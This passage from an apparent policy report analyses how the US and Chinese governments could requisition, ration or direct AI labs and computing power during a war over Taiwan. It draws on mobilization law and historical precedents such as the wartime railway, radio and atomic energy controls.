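Congress could settle most of these arguments by passing a new law, as it did with the First War Powers Act on 18 December 1941, 11 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The act let Roosevelt reorganize agencies, bypass the usual rules for war contracts and censor communications with foreign countries.

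The Second War Powers Act followed in March 1942. It let the president allocate any material or facility in short supply. It also let the government go to court to take land and buildings, along with the equipment inside them, and move in before the court had set the price. This power would suit a data centre much better than the plant seizure laws do. The act's main powers were due to expire at the end of 1944, but Congress extended them.

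A modern version could name computing services and trained models, require companies to report large groups of chips, and speed up security clearances. It would give a president the backing from Congress that Truman lacked in *Youngstown*. Congress could also draft AI researchers, as it drafted doctors during the Korean War, but it would be hard to compel them to do creative work.

### One lab and its cloud provider

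Suppose an invented lab called Tarn rents its computing power from a cloud company called Bexley. Bexley owns the equivalent of 6 million H100 chips, all in the United States, and rents 2 million of them to Tarn. China attacks Taiwan on day 1, American forces join the fighting, and Congress has kept the Defense Production Act in force.

| | Likely measure | What the firms could contest | What the government pays | Level of control |
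|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Contracts, backed by priority orders if needed | Delivery dates and limits on use | The normal price | Preferred customer or priority order |
| Day 30 | A quarter of Bexley's chips reserved for defence | The size of the share and any conditions | The price of what it uses | Allocation |
| Day 180, no new law | A larger reserved share, with more conditions | Conditions that go beyond the act | The price of what it uses | Allocation and imposed terms |
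| Day 180, new war powers law | Two Bexley data centres taken over until the war ends | Mainly the amount of compensation | Rent, and perhaps lost business | Requisition |

#### Day 1

The Pentagon asks Bexley for 300,000 chips and Tarn for its newest model. Both would probably agree and start work before anyone had drafted a full contract, as MIT did with radar in 1940. If Bexley hesitated, the government could compel it with a priority order. Bexley would still choose whose work to displace, and might pause its own advertising systems before it took chips from Tarn.

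Tarn might object to some military uses of its model, which would restart Anthropic's argument with Hegseth. The president would also ban both companies from serving customers in China and owe them nothing for the lost sales.

#### Day 30

Few new chips are arriving, and several agencies have placed more rated orders than Bexley can fill, a problem steel mills also risked in 1950. The Commerce Department therefore orders Bexley to set aside 1.5 million chips. Bexley takes 600,000 from its own products, 500,000 from smaller customers and the last 400,000 from Tarn, which loses a fifth of its computing.

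Under the Defense Production Act, before controlling the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military's needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption. Presidents Trump and Biden both made such findings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Act lists services and facilities separately from materials, so officials might claim they could ration computing without a finding. A careful president would make one anyway, because it would be easy to justify and would remove one ground for a lawsuit.

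Bexley could ask for an exemption or sue, but would normally have to obey in the meantime. Tarn would be in a worse position. In 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's output, and a customer lost a valuable contract as a result. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. By the same reasoning, a lab like Tarn that rents its chips could lose access to them without compensation.

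The government may not have to compensate companies for restricting their operations. During the Second World War, it closed gold mines to free workers for more urgent mining, and in 1958 the Supreme Court denied the mine owners compensation. Officials would therefore have a financial reason to allocate resources rather than requisition them.

#### Day 180

If Congress has passed no new law, the government can keep increasing its share of Bexley's capacity. H.R. 7688 and an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit civilian rationing to one year, but even if Congress had adopted that limit, the year would not yet be over.

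Under a new war powers law, the armed forces might take over two Bexley data centres for secret work. Suppose the law used the Communications Act's payment rule and the government offered $1 billion a year. If Bexley thought this too low, it would receive $750 million and could sue for more. It might also claim for customers who never came back. After the army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner's compensation should cover the lost value of its customer routes as well as rent.

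By this point Tarn has too few chips to train a new model on schedule. It might join a government programme in return for computing power.

### Cooperation, allocation or a single project

The case for voluntary cooperation has the most evidence behind it. Universities and companies worked willingly for Vannevar Bush, and Microsoft and Amazon helped Ukraine within hours of the invasion. Baker (2021), a former military appeals judge, gives another good example in *A DPA for the 21st Century*. During the pandemic, Biden's officials told industry to expect the use of the Defense Production Act, then worked out with companies what vaccine makers needed. Cooperation works less well when two companies need the same chips. The Starshield dispute also shows how badly an army can suffer if a service it relies on changes during a war.

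Allocation would handle scarcity better. Baker suggests keeping this power for a conflict, or for when another country makes an AI breakthrough that gives it a decisive security advantage. The best evidence for allocation is the Controlled Materials Plan of 1951, and officials would deal with far fewer firms now than in 1951.

But nobody has rationed computing on this scale, and chips are harder to ration than steel because training a large model takes many thousands of them with fast connections between them. Spare chips scattered across 20 sites may be of little use. The government might also have to ration electricity. Baker notes that officials used the act to direct energy sales during California's power crisis of 2000–01, and that they could do something similar for data centres.

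The most far-reaching option would be a single state project that brought the best researchers and most of the chips together under government direction. *AI 2027* imagines a step towards this. Supporters could point to the Radiation Laboratory, where keeping most radar research in one place worked well. But that laboratory had a year to grow before Pearl Harbor, and its scientists chose to join. Merging several AI labs would mean combining rival teams, incompatible software and different training methods during a war. We think a president would consider such a project only if advisers believed that a decisive advance in AI was months away and that no single lab had enough chips to reach it.

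If American forces fight in a war for at least six months, we roughly estimate a 95 percent chance of priority orders for AI computing, 50 percent for formal allocation, 15 percent for requisition of a large commercial data centre and 3 percent for government ownership of a frontier lab. We are least sure about allocation, because cloud companies might divide up the computing themselves to avoid formal allocation.

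### People, allies and time

Any of these plans would need people with security clearances. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. Officials could speed up clearances in a war, but many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who would be harder to clear. The Defense Production Act also exempts employment contracts from priority orders, so the government could not use the act to make a researcher work for a particular employer.

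The act allows the government to recruit unpaid experts and to train a reserve of executives for emergencies. According to Baker, the reserve was active in the 1950s and then fell into disuse, and the Obama administration revived it with little apparent effect.

Cutting off foreign customers would also cause problems. If Tarn stopped serving hospitals and banks in Germany to free up chips, it would lose revenue it needed to pay Bexley, and Germany would have good reason to look for another supplier. A president asking Germany for help against China might prefer to keep those customers' service running.

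About 18 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China, according to Epoch AI. American companies own some of it, and the US government could order them to prioritise its work. But the host government controls the site and its electricity, and might want the chips for its own armed forces. The Dutch government found with Nexperia that authority over a parent company does not guarantee control of its plants abroad. The Pentagon has non-binding arrangements with some allies that let each side request priority on defence orders, but officials would need to agree beforehand how to share computing power.

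A short war might end before most of these measures took effect. The Controlled Materials Plan began a year after North Korea invaded South Korea, and even a much faster modern version would probably take weeks to set up. If the fighting stopped after a month, the government would have used little beyond contracts, sanctions and priority orders.

If the war became nuclear, control of AI labs would hardly matter. Data centres need a working power grid and network, and after attacks on American cities the government would make rationing electricity, fuel and food a much higher priority than controlling AI training.

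## How China could mobilize its own AI companies

In a war over Taiwan, China's government would face fewer legal obstacles to directing AI companies than the US government would. Its main tool is the National Defense Mobilization Law, which the legislature passed in 2010 and revised on 28 August 2026. The revised law took effect on 1 October and gives the state explicit claims on data and software as well as factories, equipment and people. It is much less clear how quickly officials could use those claims to get useful AI to the armed forces.

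### The revised mobilization law

The 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law, as posted by the Chaozhou city government, allowed mobilization in response to a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. The revised text, in Dangjian.cn's *The National Defense Mobilization Law Takes Effect on October 1, 2026* (2026), adds "development interests" to this list. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the new wording could let Beijing use the law short of war, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. The old law didn't require a war either, so the main change is which threats count. For example, Beijing could much more easily describe an American embargo on chips as a threat to China's development than as an attack on its territory.

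The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilization, and the president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can begin mobilizing before the Standing Committee decides, as long as they report to it when they start. Xi Jinping is both president and chairman of the commission, and the legislature does not overrule the party leadership, so no institution could block him as the Supreme Court blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

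A national mobilization committee under the party's Central Committee coordinates mobilization. Provinces, cities and counties have their own committees, each led by the local party committee and with an office for daily business. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish state research centre, argues that the revision in effect removes state bodies from the decision. The legislature and cabinet formally keep their roles, but the party controls both, so OSW is probably right about how it would work in practice.

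Part of the revision writes existing practice into law. Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defense University, told China Military Online that this part codifies a reorganization the party leadership ordered in 2019. The legislature had suspended parts of the old law in 2021 to allow the reorganization.

### What the law demands of companies

Some duties apply in peacetime. Companies must give true, complete and timely answers to official surveys of what they could contribute in a war. In 2021, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had to threaten chip companies to get similar information. Companies with military production or repair tasks must also keep reserves of equipment, technology, data and software, and hold regular drills.

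Once the state has declared mobilization, anyone who supplies those firms with energy, equipment, technology, data or software must serve them first. This is similar to an American priority order. The article does not mention computing power, but its list is open-ended, so officials could easily add it.

The government can also take property. The April 2026 draft, published by NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, sets out the procedure:

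1. The armed forces submit a request.
2. A government at county level or above organizes the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a certificate.
3. The government returns the property after use, restored to its original function if the army has modified it.
4. The owner receives "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses, or for property that the government cannot repair or return.

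The draft exempts homes, household necessities and the essential supplies of care institutions. A data centre would clearly count as a civilian resource, which the draft defines to include facilities, equipment and premises used for production or services. A trained model fits the definition less well, since the only other category is "other materials". Officials would more likely demand a model under the duty to supply software. Compensation for direct losses might not cover the business Alibaba would lose if customers left its cloud service for good.

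The final law added expropriation, which in Chinese law means taking ownership, while requisition means taking temporary use. This was a smaller change than some foreign coverage suggested, because the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, in China Daily's 2020 English version, already provided compensation for both.

China could also compel individuals to serve, a power the Defense Production Act does not give the US government. Under the April draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 would owe "defence service", which includes supporting military operations, after mobilization. Specialists could be called up at older ages. Employers would keep paying those called up, and the authorities could force anyone who refused to serve. AI engineers could presumably be called up too.

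| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who holds chips | Can compel answers, but has preferred to ask | Companies must answer mobilization surveys, even in peacetime |
| Getting served first | Priority orders, in peace or war | Priority supply after mobilization |
| Taking a data centre | No clear legal power without a new law | Requisition or expropriation after mobilization |
| Assigning a researcher | The Defense Production Act exempts employment contracts | Defence service after mobilization |
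| Challenging an order | Companies sue, and sometimes win | Courts are not independent of the party |

Local officials were still explaining the law to companies in late November 2026. On 27 November, a district of Nanjing held the first of a series of public lectures for local officials, business managers and militia commanders, according to the Yangtse Evening Post. In December 2025, the head of Shanghai's data bureau lectured the mobilization office on the use of data, according to a local civil defence newsletter.

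### Intelligence law, data law and the party inside the firm

Beijing could get help from an AI company without declaring mobilization. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data when police or state security agencies need it for national security or a criminal investigation. Both laws are useful for obtaining information or quiet technical help, but they are a poor basis for directing which models a company trains over the next six months.

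China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state collect data closely related to mobilization, again "in accordance with the law". Datenna, which sells screening of Chinese companies, overstates this power in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), which argues that the law removes any legal barrier between company data and the military. But a company that wanted to rely on the law's limit would have to argue with the same authorities that were demanding the data.

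The party also has members inside the companies. Its constitution calls for a branch in any organization with at least three full members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the branch to operate. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee's influence varies, and founders usually still run the business. The state sometimes also takes a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That probably gave the investor more influence than the US government gets from owning a tenth of Intel.

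These arrangements serve military-civil fusion, a policy that aims to develop civilian and military technology together so that each can use the other's results. Samantha Hoffman, who studies Chinese mobilization, argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilize, and that companies must be ready at all times. We agree that companies have planning duties, but a company can have a duty to be ready and still spend nearly all its effort on chatbots. Thorne (2024) also testified to a US congressional commission that the preparation of private firms was still under way.

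### Steps that already direct AI firms

The Chinese state steers AI companies without using the mobilization law at all. Much of this takes the form of unpublished guidance, so the public learns of it from news reports:

- **Travel.** In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Press reports the next month described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek staff.
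- **Chip purchases.** In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.
- **Foundries.** The proposed ban on having advanced chips made abroad would cover ByteDance as well as Huawei and Alibaba, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Regulators were still considering it in September 2026.

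The Chinese state supports AI development as well as restricting it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and the construction of computing infrastructure, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025). The national five-year plan published in 2026 has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

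Telling a private company which chips it may buy is already close to imposed terms on the scale of control. No American government has controlled an AI lab's choice of domestic suppliers that tightly. War would therefore be a smaller change for a Chinese AI company than for an American one, at least in how often it deals with officials.

### Dividing up the chips in a war

The United States and its allies would stop selling chips to China on the first day of a war and make foreign data centres stop renting to Chinese companies. China would be left with its installed chips, about 4 million H100-equivalents by our earlier estimate, and whatever more its own factories could make.

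Suppose those factories deliver 240,000 H100-equivalents in a quarter, roughly Huawei's rate in 2026. The army asks for 60,000, and so do state projects such as government laboratories and power grid control. If officials approve both requests, 120,000 remain for companies. Officials could divide these equally among Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Moonshot, giving each 30,000. If they want one very large training run, they could give all 120,000 to a single company and leave the other three with the chips they already have.

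Even the whole quarter's output is only 6 percent of the installed stock, so officials who needed to act quickly would have to use existing data centres, as in the United States.

Huawei would have a conflict of interest because it designs the country's leading AI chips, runs a cloud service and develops its own models. Officials could not let it decide how many chips its rivals received. Alibaba also designs chips and would compete with Huawei for capacity at the same domestic factories, above all those of SMIC, China's largest foundry. The proposal to stop using foreign foundries would make companies compete for Chinese production lines even in peacetime.

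Chips are also not fully interchangeable, because a model developed for Nvidia hardware needs new software before it runs well on Huawei's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips for its next model, but the company ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. The switch delayed the model. Huawei's chips and software have had time to improve since then, but a sudden wartime order to move to them could cause similar delays at several companies at once.

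### Could Beijing take control at once?

The Chinese state could quickly impose some kinds of control on its AI companies. Within hours, officials could forbid researchers to leave, stop a company from releasing a model, or demand priority on its cloud service. China restricted Nexperia's exports only four days after the Dutch order. The army could also use many Chinese models without asking permission, because companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have published models that anyone can download.

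Chinese researchers are less confident about putting civilian industry to military use. According to Domino Theory, China has about 70 percent of the world's capacity to make drones, but a report by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology found that the industry could meet only 60 percent of wartime needs, mostly because civilian firms are hard to mobilize. A Beijing defence think tank argued more generally that resources are only "potential" until officials can identify, organize and legally allocate them. AI research is harder to count and inspect than drones, so AI companies could be even harder to mobilize.

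City and provincial governments built many of China's AI data centres, often to attract companies, and state-owned telecom firms run others. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the centres' spare capacity. If the network works, central officials could use it to direct computing jobs, rather than having to deal with dozens of owners that use different chips and have their own companies to protect.

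The law makes local governments responsible for carrying out requisitions. Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou, Huawei in Shenzhen and Moonshot in Beijing. Hangzhou's leaders would obey an order from Xi, but they would have a strong incentive to overstate how badly Alibaba needed its chips. Li Weihai, a law professor interviewed by China Military Online, said the revision was meant to clear up confusion over who had to write mobilization plans. Assigning that duty in law in 2026 does not ensure that good plans for AI exist.

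New research would be the hardest thing for the state to command. China's AI companies have advanced partly by competing with one another, and they guard their methods. The state could merge two teams and give their members little choice about staying, but it couldn't make them share their best ideas or work late. jhallard's warning about a coerced American lab therefore applies to China too, unless the war inspired a patriotic effort.

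If a war lasted at least six months, we think there is about an 80 percent chance that China's government would centrally allocate AI chips, though it might never announce this. Our estimate for the United States is 50 percent. The Chinese government is much less likely to take ownership of a leading private AI company, perhaps 10 percent, because officials could get most of what they wanted while leaving the founders in charge. These are rough guesses, and we are less sure of them than of our estimates for the United States.

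Preparation should still give China some advantage over a government that has to improvise. In *China’s New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, Kwiatkowski contrasts China's law, written in advance, with the wartime rules Russia had to devise after February 2022. Russia spent a year devising them, and in 2023 it put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management".

### How each government could justify the other's controls

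The dispute over the revised law shows how each side could interpret the other's preparations. An official quoted in the Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’* (2026) linked the revision to Xi's "historic mission" of unification. In *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026), Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service judged that it was meant above all for a major conflict, particularly over Taiwan. OSW saw no sign that Beijing was planning an offensive soon, but described the revision as part of long-term preparation for a possible conflict with the United States. *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, called the law a safeguard for regional peace and accused foreign critics of inventing a threat.

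OSW's reading seems most sensible to us, because a law that needed years of reorganization is weak evidence of an imminent attack. But in a crisis, officials in Washington would have to judge the law by what it allows. A president who wanted to ration computing could cite it to argue that China's AI companies were already under military direction. If the United States issued priority orders for AI chips, Beijing could then make the same argument about American companies and use "development interests" as its legal grounds.

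Suppose China starts a quarantine of Taiwan and the Pentagon responds by reserving part of a cloud company's capacity. Chinese officials cannot tell whether the Pentagon wants it for planning convoys or for training a much more powerful model. To be safe, they order Alibaba to set aside chips. American intelligence learns of the order but not its purpose, and the president's advisers recommend reserving more capacity. Both governments can end up taking more control of AI companies than they had planned.

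Outsiders would have trouble seeing how far the mobilization had gone. Satellites can show that a large data centre exists and is drawing power, but not what its chips are doing. The Chinese government usually doesn't publish its guidance to companies, and American contracts can be secret too, as those for Starshield were. Even public signs would be ambiguous. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, American officials might suspect a state takeover even if the company had only run out of chips.

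Mistrust between the US and China was already high in peacetime. Within days of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, Hoffman recounts, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of stealing capabilities from Anthropic, and the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. The two governments had agreed in May that AI safety measures were important and planned official talks for September. In a crisis, either government could use such talks to explain why it had begun rationing chips, but the other would have little way to check the explanation.

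## Whether wartime control ends when the war does

Washington and Beijing would probably both call their wartime controls over AI temporary. In the United States, some past wartime controls ended after the war and others lasted. The US government took over the railways in 1917 and returned them in 1920, but after the Second World War it kept a monopoly on atomic energy.

The best-known theory of why emergency powers last is the ratchet effect, which the economic historian Robert Higgs set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew. Higgs divided each crisis into five stages:

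1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate.
2. When the crisis begins, government expands suddenly.
3. It stays large until the crisis passes.
4. It then shrinks, but only part of the way.
5. Normal growth resumes from a higher starting point.

The shrinkage is incomplete if government ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis. Suppose an agency has 100 staff and normally adds two a year, so it would have 110 after five years. A war raises the number to 200, and the agency cuts it to 130 by the end of those five years. The ratchet has added 20 people, not 30. If the agency then stopped hiring until it was back on its old path, the war's effect on its size would have been temporary.

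Higgs cared less about the size of government than about its scope, meaning the range of economic decisions that officials control. Hiring more soldiers at market wages makes an army larger, but drafting them uses a different kind of power. He thought governments prefer such powers in a crisis partly because they hide costs. Suppose the Pentagon pays the normal rent of $14.4 million a day for 300,000 AI chips when a shortage has tripled the market price. The cloud company and the customers it turns away bear another $28.8 million a day in costs that do not appear in the budget.

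After the crisis, agencies fight to keep their programmes, and so do the firms that benefit from them. Higgs put more weight on a change in public opinion. People who have lived under controls without seeing the disasters that opponents predicted are more willing to accept controls again.

Several wartime measures have come back in peacetime. In 1917 the Trading with the Enemy Act gave President Wilson control over gold exports, and in 1933 Roosevelt used the same act to close the country's banks. In 1918 a wartime labour board backed workers' right to form unions, and Congress put very similar rights into laws in 1933 and 1935. These examples show that wartime measures can expand government power after a war, but not how often controls disappear for good.

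### How well the theory has held up

Statistical studies of public spending give the ratchet only modest support. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested whether government's share of the economy in Sweden and Britain rose more in bad times than it fell in good ones, using data from the early nineteenth century to 2006. They found some evidence of lopsided changes in Britain after 1948, but these came from rapid spending growth in good times. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of higher spending. Among the few earlier tests they review, one found no ratchet effect and another found support for it in American data, particularly after 1930.

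Sweden fits the theory poorly because it stayed out of both world wars, yet by 1980 its government was spending 60 percent of national output, compared with 43 percent in Britain. The economist Tyler Cowen used Sweden as a counterexample in an exchange on Econlib (2014). A critic replied that Sweden went through the crises of those years without fighting. That may be true, but if neutral countries also count as having had the crisis, it is hard to find a country without one to use as a comparison.

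*War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell 2015) is the study closest to Higgs's main claim. It covers all wars from 1965 to 2010 and finds that they permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. Few of those wars resembled a great-power conflict, but the result still suggests that after a Taiwan war, AI companies should worry more about lasting regulation than about state ownership.

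Rivalry between two countries could make controls last longer. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a study of US–China policy since the 1970s in which each government's expansion acts as a new crisis for the other, so neither gets the calm period in which controls usually recede. The study appeared in a journal of the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank inclined to agree with Higgs. But the mechanism is plausible and could keep both countries rationing AI chips after a ceasefire.

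### Railways: a takeover with an exit

In 1916, Congress gave the president power to take over transport in wartime. By late 1917, war traffic had overwhelmed the railways. President Wilson proclaimed a takeover on 26 December, and the government took possession two days later, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, ran the system. The companies still owned their property and received a guaranteed income.

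The Federal Control Act of March 1918, passed while the war was still on, required the government to return the railways within 21 months of the president's proclamation that a peace treaty had been ratified. Congress also stated that the act was emergency legislation and should not prejudice later decisions about who would own or regulate the railways.

A month after the armistice of November 1918, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control to January 1924. He wanted to keep the railways out of the next election campaign and to test a unified system in peacetime. He also argued that 21 months was too short to plan and carry out improvements, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. The railway unions supported the more radical Plumb Plan, under which the government would buy the railways and share control with managers and employees.

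The railway companies, their bondholders and business groups wanted private operation back, and most of the public was tired of wartime controls. A guaranteed income gave the companies little reason to cut costs. They were also running up debts to the government, and after five more years they might have owed too much to become independent again. Federal control and a six-month transition cost the Treasury at least $1.85 billion.

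Wilson returned the railways on 1 March 1920. The 21-month limit had not started to run, because the Senate had refused to approve the peace treaty. But the limit made return the default, so McAdoo had to persuade Congress to change the law, and he failed.

The companies regained only some of their old freedom. The *Transportation Act of 1920* gave the federal railway regulator power over their share and bond issues. For two years, the regulator had to aim for rates that would earn the companies about 5.5 percent on the value of their property. A company that earned more than 6 percent had to give up half the excess. Industry groups had asked for some of these changes, so the war was not the only cause. Martorelli (2024) calls the takeover reasonably successful but controversial, and notes that the government did not repeat it in the Second World War.

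### Radio: from the Navy to a private champion

The US Navy already wanted control of radio before the United States entered the First World War. In December 1916 Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, urged Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. He argued that competing stations interfered with one another and that the government needed them before war began. The Navy took over the stations on 7 April 1917, the day after Congress declared war. It then bought most of the commercial coastal stations, many of them from the American subsidiary of Britain's Marconi company. Howeth (1963) describes these purchases in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, part of a history of Navy communications.

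Hearings on a permanent monopoly began in December 1918. Representative George Edmonds accused Daniels of using public money to buy stations after the committee had declined to approve a purchase. Marconi's representatives and many amateur operators also opposed the Navy. According to TWICE, a consumer electronics trade publication, Daniels and a naval officer tacitly admitted under questioning that government control would hold back innovation. Republicans, who generally favoured private industry, had just won control of both houses of Congress. On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill.

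Naval officers still worried that Britain would dominate world communications. Marconi was negotiating to buy powerful long-distance transmitters from General Electric. In April 1919 two officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, persuaded General Electric to stop the talks and suggested that it set up an American radio company instead. They helped draft an agreement under which the Navy would ask Congress to give the new company a monopoly. Daniels hesitated, and General Electric went ahead without the agreement.

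General Electric bought out the British shareholders and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, reports that RCA allowed only US citizens as directors and limited foreign voting shares to 20 percent. It also invited a naval officer to present the government's views at board meetings. The government gave up the stations on 1 March 1920, the same day it gave up the railways, but by then RCA had a near-monopoly on American long-distance radio. A government that returned AI companies to private control might similarly try to have one trusted firm lead the industry.

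The Navy also kept a small commercial role. In June 1920 Congress allowed it to carry private messages for two years in places without adequate commercial service. Congress extended the permission twice, then made it permanent in 1927.

### Atomic energy: the monopoly that stayed

The army's Manhattan Project began in 1942. Companies such as DuPont built and operated its plants, but the government owned them. After the war, few people in Washington proposed giving the plants to private owners. The main dispute was whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge.

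The War Department supported the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have let military officers help run a powerful atomic commission. Many Manhattan Project scientists objected to the military's role and the bill's harsh secrecy rules. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian alternative, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, and Truman closed the Office of Scientific Research and Development the same year.

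The act made the government the owner of nearly all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that made it. It also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which can include ideas that private scientists have without government help. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had strengthened the case for secrecy in early 1946. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so Congress had no calm period after the war in which it might have loosened the monopoly. Hall and Yonk, introducing work by Christopher Coyne and Hall, use the term "compounded" for crises that follow one another, as Nazi Germany was followed by a nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

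The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own nuclear reactors under licence. By then, American firms wanted to build power stations, and politicians feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear technology. Secrecy about basic reactor science also seemed less useful once the Soviet Union had the bomb. But the government owned the fuel until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership, and the law on Restricted Data remains in force.

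### What separated return from retention

| | Railways | Radio | Atomic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner before the war | Private companies | Mostly private companies, plus the Navy's own stations | Nobody, because the industry did not exist |
| Threat after the war | Germany defeated | Germany defeated, but fear of British dominance | The Soviet Union |
| Time limit | 21 months after a peace treaty took effect | Control depended on wartime authority | None |
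| Civilian demand | Very large | Growing | Small until the 1950s |
| Main supporters of continued control | Railway unions and McAdoo | Daniels | Most of the government |
| Outcome | Returned with more regulation | Returned, then dominated by one firm | State monopoly, loosened in 1954 |

All the conditions in the table favoured return for the railways and retention for atomic energy, so we cannot tell which mattered most. Prior ownership probably mattered a great deal, because the railways and Marconi had shareholders and lawyers who wanted their property back. Radio also shows that a determined agency can lose when an organized industry and a majority in Congress oppose it.

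For AI, the same conditions point in different directions:

| Condition | Situation after a Taiwan war | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private companies own the labs and most data centres | Return | High |
| Threat | China probably remains a rival | Retention | High |
| Time limit | Depends on the law, and Congress often renews powers | Unclear | Low |
| Civilian demand | Businesses and households want their AI services back | Return | High |
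| Who gains | Security agencies and the favoured labs | Retention | Moderate |

Private ownership would do more to end government control of data centres than of models. If the government returned a data centre, it could no longer use the chips inside, but it could return a lab's model and keep using a copy. Data centres that the government built during the war would have no earlier owner to demand their return, so agencies would probably keep some of them.

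China would probably remain a threat even if American forces successfully defended Taiwan. A Chinese victory would strengthen the case for keeping wartime controls on AI. A lasting settlement could weaken that case, but only if it covered AI as well as Taiwan.

Civilian demand would put pressure on the government to stop reserving chips, especially once factories had recovered. It could also lead to more regulation, as it did for the railways. If hospitals and banks had suffered from losing access to AI during the war, they might ask for permanent rules on who gets computing power in an emergency.

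Firms that gained from wartime control might not want it to end. A lab that had received extra chips could argue that it needed them to stay ahead of China, while labs that had lost chips would want an open market. Security agencies would probably side with the favoured lab if they had come to use its models in their daily work.

### Which controls would last

The table gives rough guesses at how likely each kind of control is to remain five years after the fighting ends, assuming the government imposed it during the war and China is still a rival.

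| Control | Chance that it remains |
|---|---|
| Possession of commercial data centres | 10% |
| Rationing of AI chips | 20% |
| Duty to report large groups of chips or training runs | 65% |
| Secrecy rules for some AI research | 75% |
| Large defence contracts with leading labs | 95% |

Possession is the form of control least likely to last because owners would demand their property back and the government would have to keep paying for its use. Rationing would probably end when chip supplies recovered, which might take several years if the war destroyed Taiwan's factories.

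Reporting duties cost the government little, and officials would want the information in case of another crisis. Companies might accept these duties if the agencies kept their business secrets confidential. Secrecy rules could do more harm, because researchers might not be able to publish or work with foreign colleagues. The rules for nuclear secrets have lasted since 1946, but AI has a much larger civilian industry and many more foreign contributors.

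Defence contracts would need no emergency law. A lab could decline to renew one when it expired, although losing a major customer might be painful. The government could also turn wartime loans or grants into a lasting stake in a lab, as it did with grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

Legal precedents are hard to put in a table because nobody may notice them until the next crisis. If a court ruled during a Taiwan war that the Defense Production Act let the government remove a lab's limits on military use of its models, the ruling would stand after the wartime orders ended. A later president could rely on it in a much smaller emergency. Congress could change the law, but the president would probably oppose giving up the power.

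### Limits set in advance

Before agencies and companies come to depend on emergency control, Congress could decide how it should end. H.R. 7688, for example, would end civilian rationing after about 18 months, which might be too soon in a long chip shortage. A short limit also discourages planning, as McAdoo complained. A cloud company might refuse to redesign a data centre for military work if the programme could end in a year.

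Congress must vote to extend powers that expire, but it has routinely renewed the Defense Production Act, which suggests that a general expiry date is weak protection against wartime controls outlasting the war. The Navy's temporary permission to carry private messages also became permanent through renewals. Congress would find it harder to renew AI rationing without debate if it had its own deadline than if it were extended in a stopgap budget.

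H.R. 7688 would tighten some checks on emergency spending and loosen others. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would end an exception that lets presidents skip advance notice to Congress for large loans under the act during a national emergency. It would also let officials approve large purchases and subsidies without an act of Congress, which current law requires above $50 million. The act's fund could keep up to $2 billion of uncommitted money from one year to the next, instead of $750 million. The looser rules would help the government respond faster, but also make it easier to build lasting ties with chosen companies.

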